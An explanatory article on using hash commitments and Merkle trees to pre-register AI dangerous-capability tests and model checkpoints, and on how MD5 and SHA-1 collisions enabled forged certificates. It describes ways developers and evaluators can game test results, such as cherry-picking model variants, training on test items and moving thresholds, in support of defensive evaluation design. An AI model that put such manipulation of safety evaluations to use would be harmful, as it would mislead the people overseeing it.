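# Hash commitments for pre-registering AI safety tests, and what the SHA-1 collisions show about their limits

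## Hashes, commitments and tests fixed in advance

A hash commitment is a short string that somebody computes from a file and publishes while keeping the file private. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the computation, and if the two strings match, the file is almost certainly the one the publisher started from. In AI safety, the technique could fix both the test files and the model file before a test takes place.

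Suppose an AI developer, the party that trains a model and controls its weights, announces that its new model has passed a dangerous-capability test. Such a test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Passing means scoring below 85%, and the model scored 81%. A reader of the announcement cannot tell whether anyone had set the threshold at 85% before the score was known, and the model would have failed with a threshold of 80%. The reader also cannot tell whether the questions are the ones the evaluator (the party that writes or runs the test) first wrote, or whether the developer chose this version of the model before the test.

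None of this requires cheating. A funding pitch on the crowdfunding site Manifund uses the same figure in the question "can you show that the 85% was picked before the run?" Usually nobody can, because the threshold, metric, dataset and random seed appear in the same document as the result, with no evidence of which came first. The pitch's author also read 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme that asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in three. This count deserves some caution because the author made it alone and is raising money for a tool to close this gap, but the method and the record for each document are public.

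### The files behind a result

An *evaluation suite* consists of the files that define a test. The items are the questions or tasks, and the answer key records what counts as a correct response. The scoring code compares the model's responses with the key and calculates the percentage correct. A settings file fixes the instructions that precede each item, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and the random seed, a number that lets somebody else repeat any random choices exactly. The pass threshold may be a single line of text. Changing any of these can turn a fail into a pass. If the model above solves 81% of the items with one attempt and 88% with three, changing one character in the settings file decides whether it passes.

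A *checkpoint* is a file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Developers save many checkpoints during training and may continue training after a test, so "the model" in an announcement does not identify a single checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same model can score differently on a dangerous-capability test, for example because the developer trained the later one to refuse harmful requests.

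### Pre-registration in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. A clinical trial can measure many outcomes, and a drug that does nothing for the outcome it was meant to improve may look good on another by chance. Even a single outcome can be defined in several ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, close to no effect, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers record the design, the analysis and the criteria for success before they know the results. Under *Clinical Trials*, a policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), journals should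 consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public registry by the time the first patient consented to take part. Registration is meant, among other purposes, to prevent selective publication and selective reporting, and according to the policy, registering a trial after the fact serves none of these purposes.

Psychologists adopted the practice with an emphasis on analysis. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) write that its purpose is to separate predictions from explanations devised after seeing the data. They do not expect researchers to follow every plan to the letter. In one of their examples, a researcher registers a study of 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some fall asleep, which her plan did not cover. She can still change the plan if she reports what she changed and why, because readers can compare her report with the registered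 plan and judge how much the change matters.

Departures from the plan are common. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, a study of trials at German university medical centres, the published main outcome differed from the latest registry entry in 120 of 292 trials, or 41%. Prieto and colleagues stress that a changed outcome is not in itself bias, since there may be a good scientific reason for it. Failing to disclose the change is harder to defend, and it is also common. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* cites an earlier check of pre-registered papers in the journal *Psychological Science*, in which only 18% either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure. These figures suggest that registration does not by itself make researchers keep to their plans or disclose changes, but nobody could have counted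 the departures without the registered plans. Nosek and colleagues concede that the evidence that registration improves reproducibility is mostly correlational.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, who propose a protocol for pre-registering AI tests in *PREP-Eval*, compare AI developers to drug companies because both gain from showing their product in a good light. They find that the reports the largest developers publish with new models contain very little about why the developer chose the tests it reports, or whether it ran others and left them out.

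A trial registry works by letting everyone read the plan. That is awkward for a dangerous-capability test, because public questions can end up in the next model's training data and some may themselves be hazardous. A developer will be even less willing to publish its model's weights. The tester and the developer both need a way to register a file without showing it.

### Hash functions and the cost of a match

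A *hash function* is a public algorithm that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's *digest*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives "digital fingerprint" as a synonym for *message digest*. SHA-1, the function in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995), produces a digest of 160 bits, and its successor SHA-256 produces one of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Both process a file in blocks of 512 bits, mixing each block into an internal state that becomes the digest after the last block. A small change anywhere in the file therefore carries through to the digest. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

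There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must have the same digest. A hash function's security depends on how hard such files are to find. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three searches that should be infeasible and are easy to confuse with one another.

A *preimage* is a file that yields a given digest. Someone who sees only a digest printed in a newspaper and produces a document that hashes to it has found a preimage.

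A *second preimage* is a different file with the same digest as a given file that the attacker did not prepare. For example, a tenant might take the lease the landlord wrote and produce another with the same digest but half the rent.

A *collision* is a pair of different files with the same digest, where whoever finds the pair chooses both files. For example, a landlord could prepare two different leases with the same digest before the tenant sees either.

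The landlord's task is far easier than the tenant's because of the birthday effect. In a room of 23 people, the chance that some two of them share a birthday is just over one half. The room must hold 253 other people before the chance that one of them shares a particular person's birthday passes one half. Both cases involve 253 comparisons, since 23 people form 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs.

Digests behave like birthdays in a year of 2^b days, where b is the length of the digest in bits. Whoever computes n digests has n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^b. A match becomes likely once the number of pairs approaches 2^b, which happens when n is near the square root of 2^b, that is, 2^(b/2). (For even odds, n is about 1.18 times that.) A tenant who must hit one particular digest gets only a single useful comparison from each attempt and needs on the order of 2^b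 attempts. These are the generic costs, meaning the work an attacker faces who knows no weakness in the function and simply tries files:

| Search | 160-bit digest (SHA-1) | 256-bit digest (SHA-256) |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | 2^160 | 2^256 |
| Second preimage | 2^160 | 2^256 |
| Collision | 2^80 | 2^128 |

A machine that computes a billion billion digests per second would get through 2^80 attempts in two weeks. It would need about eleven trillion years for 2^128, and some four billion times longer than that for 2^160. So even if the function has no flaw, a 160-bit digest gives ample protection against a second preimage but rather thin protection against a collision.

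An actual hash function can be weaker than the generic figures, but never stronger. NIST puts the collision strength of SHA-1 at less than 80 bits because researchers found shortcuts, and SHA-1 collisions now exist. File length also matters, but only for second preimages. For SHA-1 and SHA-256, NIST reduces the second-preimage strength by the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks in the file. A 140-gigabyte checkpoint has roughly 2^31 blocks, which lowers the strength to about 129 bits for SHA-1 and 225 bits for SHA-256. Despite this large reduction, finding a second preimage remains far from feasible for either function.

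### Commitments and signatures

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a file now and lets its owner reveal the file later for others to check. *Opening* the commitment means revealing the file and anything else that went into the computation, so that others can recompute the digest. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say that a commitment must be *binding*, meaning that nobody can open it to two different files, and *hiding*, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file before the opening. They have in mind AI developers, who could commit to their training data or weights and open the commitment only to a regulator.

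The simplest way to commit to a file is to publish its digest, and the hash function makes that commitment binding. The committing party chooses the file, so if it can find a collision, meaning two files with the same digest, it can publish that digest and later reveal whichever file suits it. Binding therefore depends on collision resistance, the weakest of the hash function's security properties.

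Even specialists can blur the distinction between preimage resistance and collision resistance. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published digests of documents about unpatched software flaws, using SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. They name preimage resistance as the property they rely on, and add that "for similar reasons" they cannot reveal a different document later. Preimage resistance does bear on the secrecy of the documents. But because they wrote the documents themselves, their promise not to swap them rests on collision resistance. A generic collision attack on their 224-bit digests would take about 2^112 hash computations, which is an ample security margin. They also acknowledge that a commitment proves little before it is opened, since the files "could be empty".

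A hash alone may not hide a file's contents. Hash functions are public and fast, so anyone can guess at the file, hash the guess and compare. If an evaluator commits to a file that contains only a pass threshold in whole percentages, an outsider can try all 101 candidates and find the threshold within a second. To prevent this, the evaluator hashes the file together with a *salt*, random data kept secret until the opening. If the salt has 256 random bits, guessing the threshold no longer helps, because the outsider would have to guess the salt as well.

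A digest also doesn't show who published it, but a *digital signature* does. The signer computes the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer often hashes the document first and gives the digest to the signature algorithm. The algorithm's input is then short and of fixed length, however long the document is, but the signature is tied to the document only through the digest. If a second document has the same digest, the signature is equally valid for it, and nobody can tell from the signature which document the signer meant to sign. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, therefore rates a hash function for use in signatures by its collision resistance.

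Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses hash commitments on a large scale. It uses Claude to find security flaws in open-source software and must keep the details private while the maintainers prepare a fix. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger (Anthropic, 2026) held 7,349 commitments, one for each finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how they work. Each commitment is the SHA-3 digest of a single document with a strictly prescribed layout, since one stray space would change the digest. The document includes the SHA-256 digest of a separate file that demonstrates the flaw, so one published value fixes both. A single commitment could cover an evaluation suite or a checkpoint with many files in the same way, through a list of their digests. Once the details are public, a reader can download the document, hash it and compare the result with the ledger. Anthropic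 treats edits to a finding much as pre-registration treats deviations from a plan. The new version gets a new digest and a new entry, and the old digest stays visible, marked as withdrawn.

Anthropic discloses one weakness in the ledger. The commitment dates come from the company's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the digest or first listed it. Because a digest contains no date, an outsider can rely only on the day the digest demonstrably became public.

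Applied to a safety test, the procedure has five steps:

1. Hash: the evaluator computes the digest of the evaluation suite with a salt, and the developer does the same for the checkpoint.
2. Publish: each of them puts the digest where others can see it and record the date.
3. Test: the evaluator runs the suite on the checkpoint.
4. Open: each of them reveals the committed files and the salt, to the public or to an agreed inspector.
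5. Check: whoever receives the files recomputes the digests and compares them with the published ones.

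## What a commitment can prove about a test set or a weight file

The five steps are worth following only if nobody can start with one file and finish with another. For a hash commitment, this can be shown with a short proof.

### Why two openings make a collision

Write the commitment as

com = H(salt, file)

where H is the hash function, and the committing party joins the salt and the file into one string before hashing.

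Suppose a developer opens the same commitment, com, as checkpoint A with salt r for one inspector and as checkpoint B with salt s for another. Both inspectors find a match, so H(r, A) = com = H(s, B). Because the checkpoints differ, the inputs to H also differ, and two different inputs with the same digest are a collision. Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways has therefore found a collision, so the commitment is binding, meaning nobody can swap the file, as long as nobody can find collisions in H. Lecture notes from Stanford University give this argument, and *Notes for Lecture 10* (Zhandry and Zhang, 2021) also derives binding from collision resistance.

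The proof needs the salt to have a fixed length. If it could have any length, the developer could move the last byte of the salt to the front of the file. The joined string and its digest would stay the same, so the developer would have a different file with the same digest without finding a collision. Fixing the salt at 32 bytes, for example, prevents this.

This kind of binding holds only against parties with limited computing power. Collisions in SHA-256 must exist, but as Balan and colleagues point out, this can be proved without knowing an actual pair. Zhandry and Zhang explain that no commitment can be both binding and hiding against unlimited computing power. If com reveals nothing about the file, it must be compatible with other files, and somebody with unlimited computing power could find an opening to one of them.

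Halevi and Micali note in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* that a commitment can still protect the receiver if its mathematical assumption is only partly wrong, for example if the sender can break the scheme but not within the hour before the opening. A short wait between commitment and opening gives less protection with a fixed, public function like SHA-256, because a dishonest party can spend years looking for a collision before it publishes anything. An evaluator can remove this head start by sending the developer a fresh random string to place in front of the salt and the checkpoint. Two colliding files that the developer prepared earlier would then almost certainly have different digests.

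### Guessable files

Binding protects the reader of a commitment, and hiding protects its owner. A file that contains only a pass threshold is extremely easy to guess, and an answer key is not much harder. A key to ten questions with four options each has only 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible versions. A computer that calculates a hundred million digests per second could try them all in about a hundredth of a second.

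A longer key adds little protection against an outsider who already knows most of the answers. A hundred such questions have 4^100 possible keys, far too many to try. But an outsider who has the questions and is sure of 90 answers only has to guess the other ten, which brings the number of possible keys back to 1,048,576. For dangerous-capability tests, that outsider might well be a developer with a capable model.

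A file of 70 billion trained weights is different, since nobody could guess it. According to slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a bare digest H(m) hides the message m only if m itself looks random. Even so, somebody who already has a copy of the checkpoint can recognise it by its digest. If a developer committed to an unaltered copy of a model that another company had published, anyone could discover this by hashing the public files, unless the commitment included a secret salt.

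Collision resistance does not guarantee that a salt will keep the file hidden. Halevi and Micali point out that a collision-resistant hash function can still leak part of its input. For example, a function could output the SHA-256 digest followed by the last byte of the file. Any collision in this function would also be a collision in SHA-256, so commitments would still be binding, but anyone could read the last byte.

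Halevi and Micali's own scheme needs only a collision-resistant hash to hide the file. The sender first hashes the file to a short digest s and draws a random string x several times as long as s. The sender then picks a function h that maps x to s from a family of simple mixing functions, and publishes h and the digest of x. So many strings share that digest that even a receiver with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about x, and therefore almost nothing about s. To open the commitment, the sender reveals x and the file.

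Most people use the simpler H(salt, file) and assume that the hash function behaves like a random function, which is how the Stanford notes derive hiding. This assumption is stronger than collision resistance, but it seems reasonable for SHA-256. An evaluator who wants to keep a hazardous test secret for decades could still justify the extra work of Halevi and Micali's scheme.

### Hashmarks: a benchmark with hashed answers

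*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), an early proposal for AI safety tests, could not use a secret salt. It was meant to let developers test their own models on subjects such as bioterrorism without anyone publishing a list of correct answers that would amount to a manual. Experts write questions and hash the answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the experts return hashed answers. Without reading any of the answers, the auditor drops every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, and publishes the rest in plain text with the hashed answers.

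A developer asks its model a question, hashes the response and looks for a match. Everyone must be able to compute the same digest, so the salt has to be public. Bricman uses the question itself as the salt. A public salt stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it for every question, but the attacker can still guess answers to a single question.

Bricman's main defence is to slow down each guess by using a hash function designed to take a lot of time and memory. With the settings Bricman suggests, one core of an ordinary 2023 processor computes about one digest per minute. Trying both answers to a yes/no question would still take only two minutes. If the answer is one of 100,000 chemical names, a single core needs up to 69 days to find it, but a thousand rented cores need less than two hours. Bricman concludes that answers should be "obscure, yet unambiguous".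 They must be unambiguous because a correct answer with a different spelling would not match, so the method does not work for essays, plans or most computer code.

Language models also make guessing easier. A model that rarely gives the right answer on its first attempt may give it somewhere in its first hundred, and an attacker could test those hundred candidates in under two hours on one core. Bricman calls this "likelihood prioritization" and admits that slow hashing and salting are the only defences against it. He replies that a model whose guesses come that close already has some of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make guessing require a lot of computation, not to make it impossible. This is a fair reply, but it means that the protection weakens as models improve, and published digests cannot be withdrawn.

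Hashmarks also do not prove a result to anyone else, because a developer can run the test in private and report any score it likes, as Bricman acknowledges. A later proposal, *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), would store expected outputs as commitments that the testing software can check but the development team cannot read. If the software keeps a secret salt from the team, short answers would be safer there than in a hashmark.

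### Opening one item out of 500

An evaluator may want to reveal only part of a suite, for example to let an inspector check one disputed question without seeing the other 499. The inspector can't check that question against a single digest of the whole suite, because recomputing the digest requires every file. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem.

The evaluator hashes each of the 500 items with its own salt and adds 12 fillers to reach 512, which is 2^9. It then joins the 512 digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 256 digests. Repeating this gives 128, then 64, and after nine levels a single digest, the *root*. The evaluator publishes only the root and the number of items.

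To open item 137, the evaluator reveals the item, its salt and nine digests. The first digest covers item 138, the second covers items 139 and 140, the third covers items 141 to 144, and so on up to the ninth, which covers the whole second half of the tree. The inspector hashes the item with its salt, joins the result to the first digest and hashes again, then repeats this step with each remaining digest. The final result should equal the root. At 32 bytes each, the nine SHA-256 digests take up 288 bytes.

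The tree is as binding as a single hash. If the evaluator could open item 137 to two different questions, both calculations would end in the same root, so somewhere on the way up two different inputs must have given the same digest, which is a collision. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes hash trees for committing to training data, gives the size of a proof for one of n documents as log2 n digests. For 500 items, the saving over a plain list of digests (16,000 bytes) is hardly important. It matters more for a 140-gigabyte checkpoint cut into one-megabyte pieces, where a proof for one piece takes 18 digests (576 bytes) and a plain list would take about 4.5 megabytes.

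Each item needs its own salt because opening item 137 also reveals the digest of item 138. If item 138 were only the letter of a correct answer, with no salt, anyone could recover it by hashing the four possible letters. A salt shared by all items would not prevent this, because the first opening would make the salt public.

Even with separate salts, a theoretical question remains, because the usual definition of hiding covers only a single commitment. In a *selective opening attack*, an attacker sees many commitments and then chooses which ones to have opened. Showing that the others stay hidden takes a separate proof. Xiao, in *Round-optimal black-box statistically binding selective-opening secure commitments*, constructs commitments with such a proof from collision-resistant hash functions, but they require four rounds of messages between the parties. For test suites, similarity between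 items is probably a greater worry. If an evaluator produced 50 items from one template, opening one reveals much of the other 49, whatever the hash function.

If the evaluator picks which items to open, it can show the inspector its best questions. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced model training, deals with the same problem by drawing the parts to inspect at random after the commitments are public. Suppose 25 of the 500 items have a wrong answer key. An inspector who opens 20 items at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 25, and opening 60 raises the chance to 96%.

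### The order of events

Even a perfect commitment is of little use if it comes too late. The developer must commit to the checkpoint before seeing any test item, and the evaluator must commit to the suite before seeing any result. Both then open their commitments. As long as both commitments hide their contents, they can be published in either order, since neither party learns anything from the other's digest.

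If the developer sees the test first, it can train the model on the questions, or try several checkpoints and commit to the one with the most convenient score. The commitment is still valid, but it locks in a model fitted to the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on an audit set known beforehand could score under 30% on fresh data, though they worked mainly with decision trees rather than language models. They also reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models by cryptographic proof and found six at least partly open to this problem. They write that the most important question about such a scheme is whether the developer has to commit before it sees the audit data.

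Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model. The developer commits to the model first, and the auditor then draws the test items at random from the kind of data the model will be used on. Luck and colleagues prove that passing such an audit is also evidence about the model's error rate on new data, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of items, n. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. A model with a true error rate above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, this probability is below one in a thousand. With 500 items, the same assurance requires a margin of almost nine points, so a model could pass with a true error rate about 17 points above the target.

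The theorem is hard to apply to a dangerous-capability test because experts write each item by hand, so there is usually no large supply to draw from at random. An evaluator can still get the benefit of fixing the checkpoint first, though not the exact guarantee, by withholding the items from the developer until then.

The K Prize, a competition for AI systems that fix software problems, follows this order without a hash. Its founder, Konwinski (2024), announced in *konwinski prize* that the organisers would collect a new test set after the submission deadline. In the first round, 616 teams entered, and Konwinski (2025) explained in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers began collecting test problems once submissions had closed. The winner solved 7.5% of them, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. This score reflects the smaller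 models of 2025 and a deliberately hard test, so it doesn't measure how much seeing the problems earlier would have helped. The order depends on trusting the organisers to keep the submissions unchanged, which outsiders could check if the organisers published a digest of each one.

The evaluator can also cheat by committing only after it has seen the result. In the earlier example, passing meant scoring below 85%, and the model scored 81%, or 405 correct answers out of 500. If the evaluator removes 24 items that the model got wrong before committing, the score becomes 405 out of 476, or 85.1%, and the model fails. An evaluator who wants to please the developer can instead raise the threshold or remove items that the model answered correctly.

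In a subtler version, the evaluator tries draft items on the model and then commits before the official run. There can be good reasons for such trials. For *First Proof Second Batch*, a test of AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) first tried candidate problems on several public models to check whether the models could understand them and whether the literature already held an easy solution. They dropped two problems as a result, and none of the models solved any of the ten that remained. A suite filtered this way will tend to make those models look weaker than an unfiltered one would, so readers need to know about the filter, which Abouzaid and colleagues describe.

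The first round of the same project used nearly this procedure in public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions on 6 February 2026, posted the answers in encrypted form and announced that they would release them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with an AI system. Encryption kept the answers hidden, but it is not always binding, because some methods let a person prepare one encrypted file that yields two different texts under two different keys. A salted digest of the answers would rule this out. The AI systems were also not fixed beforehand, and the participants ran them themselves. For the second round, the organisers ran every test on their own cloud account, with systems that had to solve all ten problems in one attempt.

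Finally, a party can refuse to open its commitment. A developer that dislikes its score can say it has lost the salt, and the other party cannot use the commitment to force it to reveal the checkpoint. The parties can prepare for this by leaving a sealed copy of the files and salts with somebody both trust, or by agreeing in advance that failing to open a commitment counts as failing the test.

### What a perfect hash leaves open

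The result can mislead in four ways even if nobody can find a collision, both parties commit in the right order, and every digest matches.

A developer can commit to 27 variants of a model, have them all tested and open only the commitment to the one with the best result. Digests are easy to produce and look random, so an outsider cannot tell that these 27 belong to nearly identical models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer.

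A developer who tests enough variants of a model will probably get a pass by chance alone. If passing means scoring below 85% on a sample of 500 items, a model that would solve 87% of all possible items of that kind has about an 8% chance of passing a single test by luck. With 27 equally capable variants whose scores vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

The usual reply is a public registry with one entry per test. Each entry states in plain words who is testing which model on what, alongside the digests, and stays visible even if the commitment is never opened. Twenty-seven entries for one model would be hard to overlook. This works only if the registry checks identities, or a developer could spread its entries over several names. The registry also doesn't stop a party from running a test privately and registering it after seeing the result. To prevent that,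 the evaluator has to withhold the test suite from the developer.

**Weight files and test scores.** A digest fixes the exact bytes of a checkpoint, but the score also depends on things outside the weight file, including the instructions before each item, the method for sampling the model's words, the tools, the limits on time and text, and the numerical precision of the calculation. For example, the research group Epoch AI describes in *SWE-bench Verified* how it runs a well-known programming test. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks, limits the model to 2 million newly processed tokens (pieces of words) and 20 million cached ones, and makes it submit its unfinished work when it passes either limit. In *First Proof Second Batch*, academic teams wrote programs that call existing models repeatedly, and Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that such programs can produce better mathematics than the models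 they call, though at a substantial cost. A committed checkpoint with a reassuring score on a dangerous-capability test could therefore be considerably more capable in somebody else's software.

Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the digest but not the model's behaviour. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the same problem for training data, where tiny changes in wording give a different digest even though the meaning is the same. A failed match therefore shows that the files differ, but someone still has to find out whether the difference matters.

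The commitment should cover everything that affects the run: the weights, the instructions, the sampling settings, the tools, the numerical format and the software version. Repeated runs may still give slightly different answers, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The plan should therefore specify how many runs there will be and how the evaluator will combine their results. A file's digest cannot show whether the developer ran the committed checkpoint.

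**Earlier access to the test.** A commitment does not prove that the test was new to the developer, because an evaluator can commit today to a suite the developer has had for a year. Developers train on large amounts of text from the internet, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it nearly inevitable that some test items end up in training data. Private items can leak too. *Double Blind Evals* points out that when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's service, the developer receives every question in plain text. In the trials before the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the use of their data for training, but they noted that Google would still keep it for three days and OpenAI for 30. They also note that OpenAI, which paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath, has access to some of its problems and solutions.

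Checking a model afterwards for signs that it has seen the test items is not dependable, because these signs can be weak in modern models, according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). Writing new items after the developer has committed to the checkpoint is much more convincing, because the committed weights cannot contain traces of questions that did not exist. This takes a lot of expert time, and the items cannot be reused once the developer has seen them. *Double Blind Evals* therefore proposes sending the weights and the questions, both encrypted, into protected hardware where neither party can read the other's files.

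Another reply is to commit to the training data as well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists methods for a developer to commit to its data before training and later prove that every training step used only that data. An inspector could then search the data for test items, but would also have to look for paraphrases and translations, which comparing digests would miss.

**The quality of the test.** A commitment can prove that a test set has not changed, but not that its tests are sound. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 human-checked tasks, as a more reliable version of an older programming test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or roughly one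 in six of the whole suite, and the true share could be higher, since nobody audited the rest. OpenAI also found that models had trained on solutions to the tasks. If somebody had published a digest of the suite on the day it appeared, the digest would still match the faulty tests.

Reviewing a test set before committing to it can catch faults. For the second round of *First Proof*, an expert referee checked each human solution before the test, and two or three referees graded each AI solution without knowing which system had written it. With a hash tree, an evaluator can arrange a similar check of a secret suite by opening a random sample to an independent inspector before the run. If a fault is found only afterwards, the evaluator can correct it openly, publish a digest of the new version and report the scores on both versions.

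## How SHA-1 collisions let forged documents pass as the signed originals

A hash commitment is binding only as long as nobody can find a collision. A team from a Dutch research institute and Google published a collision for SHA-1, which dates from 1995, in February 2017. In January 2020, two cryptographers published a more dangerous kind. Both teams explained the mathematics, what the attack cost, and how a forger could use it against someone who signs documents.

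### Why identical endings keep a collision intact

SHA-1, which the US National Security Agency designed, first adds padding to the end of a file, including a record of the file's length. It then works through the 64-byte blocks from a fixed, public starting state. An internal function h, the *compression function*, combines the state with each block in turn:

state 1 = h(state 0, block 1)

state 2 = h(state 1, block 2)

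The state after the last block is the digest. SHA-256 and MD5, an older function with a 128-bit digest, have the same structure.

The state is the only thing that h carries over from earlier blocks. Suppose two different files of equal length reach the same state after their tenth block, and are identical from the eleventh block on. Then h receives the same inputs for both files at every later block, so the two digests match. Whoever finds one collision can therefore make unlimited colliding pairs by adding the same ending, of any length, to both files, without searching for another collision.

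Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of collision by how the files begin. In an *identical-prefix collision*, both files begin with the same content P, continue with different blocks C and C′, and may share any ending S:

H(P ‖ C ‖ S) = H(P ‖ C′ ‖ S)

The sign ‖ means that the parts follow each other in one file. In a *chosen-prefix collision*, the attacker picks two different beginnings, P and P′:

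H(P ‖ C ‖ S) = H(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

The blocks C and C′ are the output of a long computation. They look random, and the attacker has little control over their content. In an identical-prefix collision, the files differ only in these blocks, so giving the files different meanings takes some ingenuity. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker can put a meaningful difference at the start, such as a different name in each file.

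For a 160-bit hash function without flaws, finding either an identical-prefix or a chosen-prefix collision takes about 2^80 hash computations. Leurent and Peyrin write in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that shortcuts are much harder to find for chosen-prefix collisions, because two different prefixes leave the function in two states whose differences the attacker does not control.

### The forged certificate authority of 2008

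The danger first became clear with MD5. A secure website identifies itself to a browser with a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to its public key. A company called a certificate authority checks the site's owner and signs the certificate, and browsers come with a list of trusted authorities.

*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) traces how collisions were applied to certificates after researchers presented the first MD5 collision in 2004. In 2005, three cryptographers made two certificates with the same MD5 digest, so a signature on one was also valid for the other. They had only an identical-prefix collision, and a certificate gives the owner's name before the key, so both certificates bore the same name and were of little use to a fraudster. Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5, which arrived in 2007, allowed the two certificates to carry different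 names.

In 2008 the team bought an ordinary website certificate from a commercial certificate authority that still used MD5. They had designed their request so that it would have the same digest as a second certificate, which the authority never saw and which made its holder a certificate authority. De Weger (2008), in *Short announcement*, told a cryptography mailing list that the team had copied the signature from the purchased certificate to the forged one, and that all common browsers would accept the forged certificate.

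With the forged certificate, the team could have issued valid certificates for any bank's or shop's website, including those whose own certificates used a stronger hash function. They had set its expiry date in 2004 to prevent misuse. The heaviest part of the computation took about three days on some 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles and would have taken a typical desktop computer 32 years. The certificates they bought for testing cost around US$700.

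Sotirov and colleagues said their method copies a signature only between two certificates that the same attacker has specially constructed. Websites with ordinary MD5 certificates did not need to replace them, because nobody could move those signatures to another file.

Attackers have also used this kind of forgery in practice. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program aimed at computers in the Middle East. Its makers had used a chosen-prefix collision in MD5 to forge a signature, which let them disguise the program as a Windows update.

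### SHA-1 from the first attack to the first collision

In 2005, the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described the first attack on the whole of SHA-1. It could find a collision in about 2^69 hash computations, 2,048 times fewer than 2^80. Schneier wrote in *SHA-1 Broken* that the attack "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures, though not for uses in which collisions are harmless. But the attack was still theoretical. A single graphics card of the kind researchers used ten years later would have needed roughly 5,000 years to carry it out.

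For the next decade, researchers practised on weakened versions. SHA-1 mixes each block into the state in 80 steps, and a version with fewer steps is easier to attack. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, lists the collisions that various teams found: 64 steps with 2^35 computations, 70 with 2^44, 73 with 2^50.7 and 75 with 2^57.7. Going from 70 steps to 75 took about 13,000 times as much computation, which helps explain why the full 80 took so long. A group in Graz, Austria, tried to find a collision for all 80 steps using volunteers' home computers, but by its own estimate it had covered less than a tenth of the search after a year and a half. In 2013 Stevens published a better attack, which would take an estimated 2^61 computations, but he had not produced a collision with it.

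In 2015 Stevens and colleagues found a collision in the compression function h with all 80 steps. The search took 2^57.5 hash computations, about ten days' work on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost about US$2,000. This "freestart" collision was not yet a collision in SHA-1, because the researchers chose the starting states, a slightly different one for each file, whereas SHA-1 always starts from the same fixed state. No efficient method is known for turning a freestart collision into a real one.

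Functions built like SHA-1 are usually trusted because of a proof that the whole function resists collisions if h does. After the experiment, that proof no longer applied to SHA-1. Stevens and colleagues also used the experiment's timings to forecast that a full collision would cost between US$75,000 and US$120,000 in rented computing. In 2012 Schneier had predicted a cost of about US$700,000 in 2015 and US$173,000 in 2018, and he considered the 2018 figure affordable for criminals. The new forecast was below that figure, so by his standard criminals could already afford a collision.

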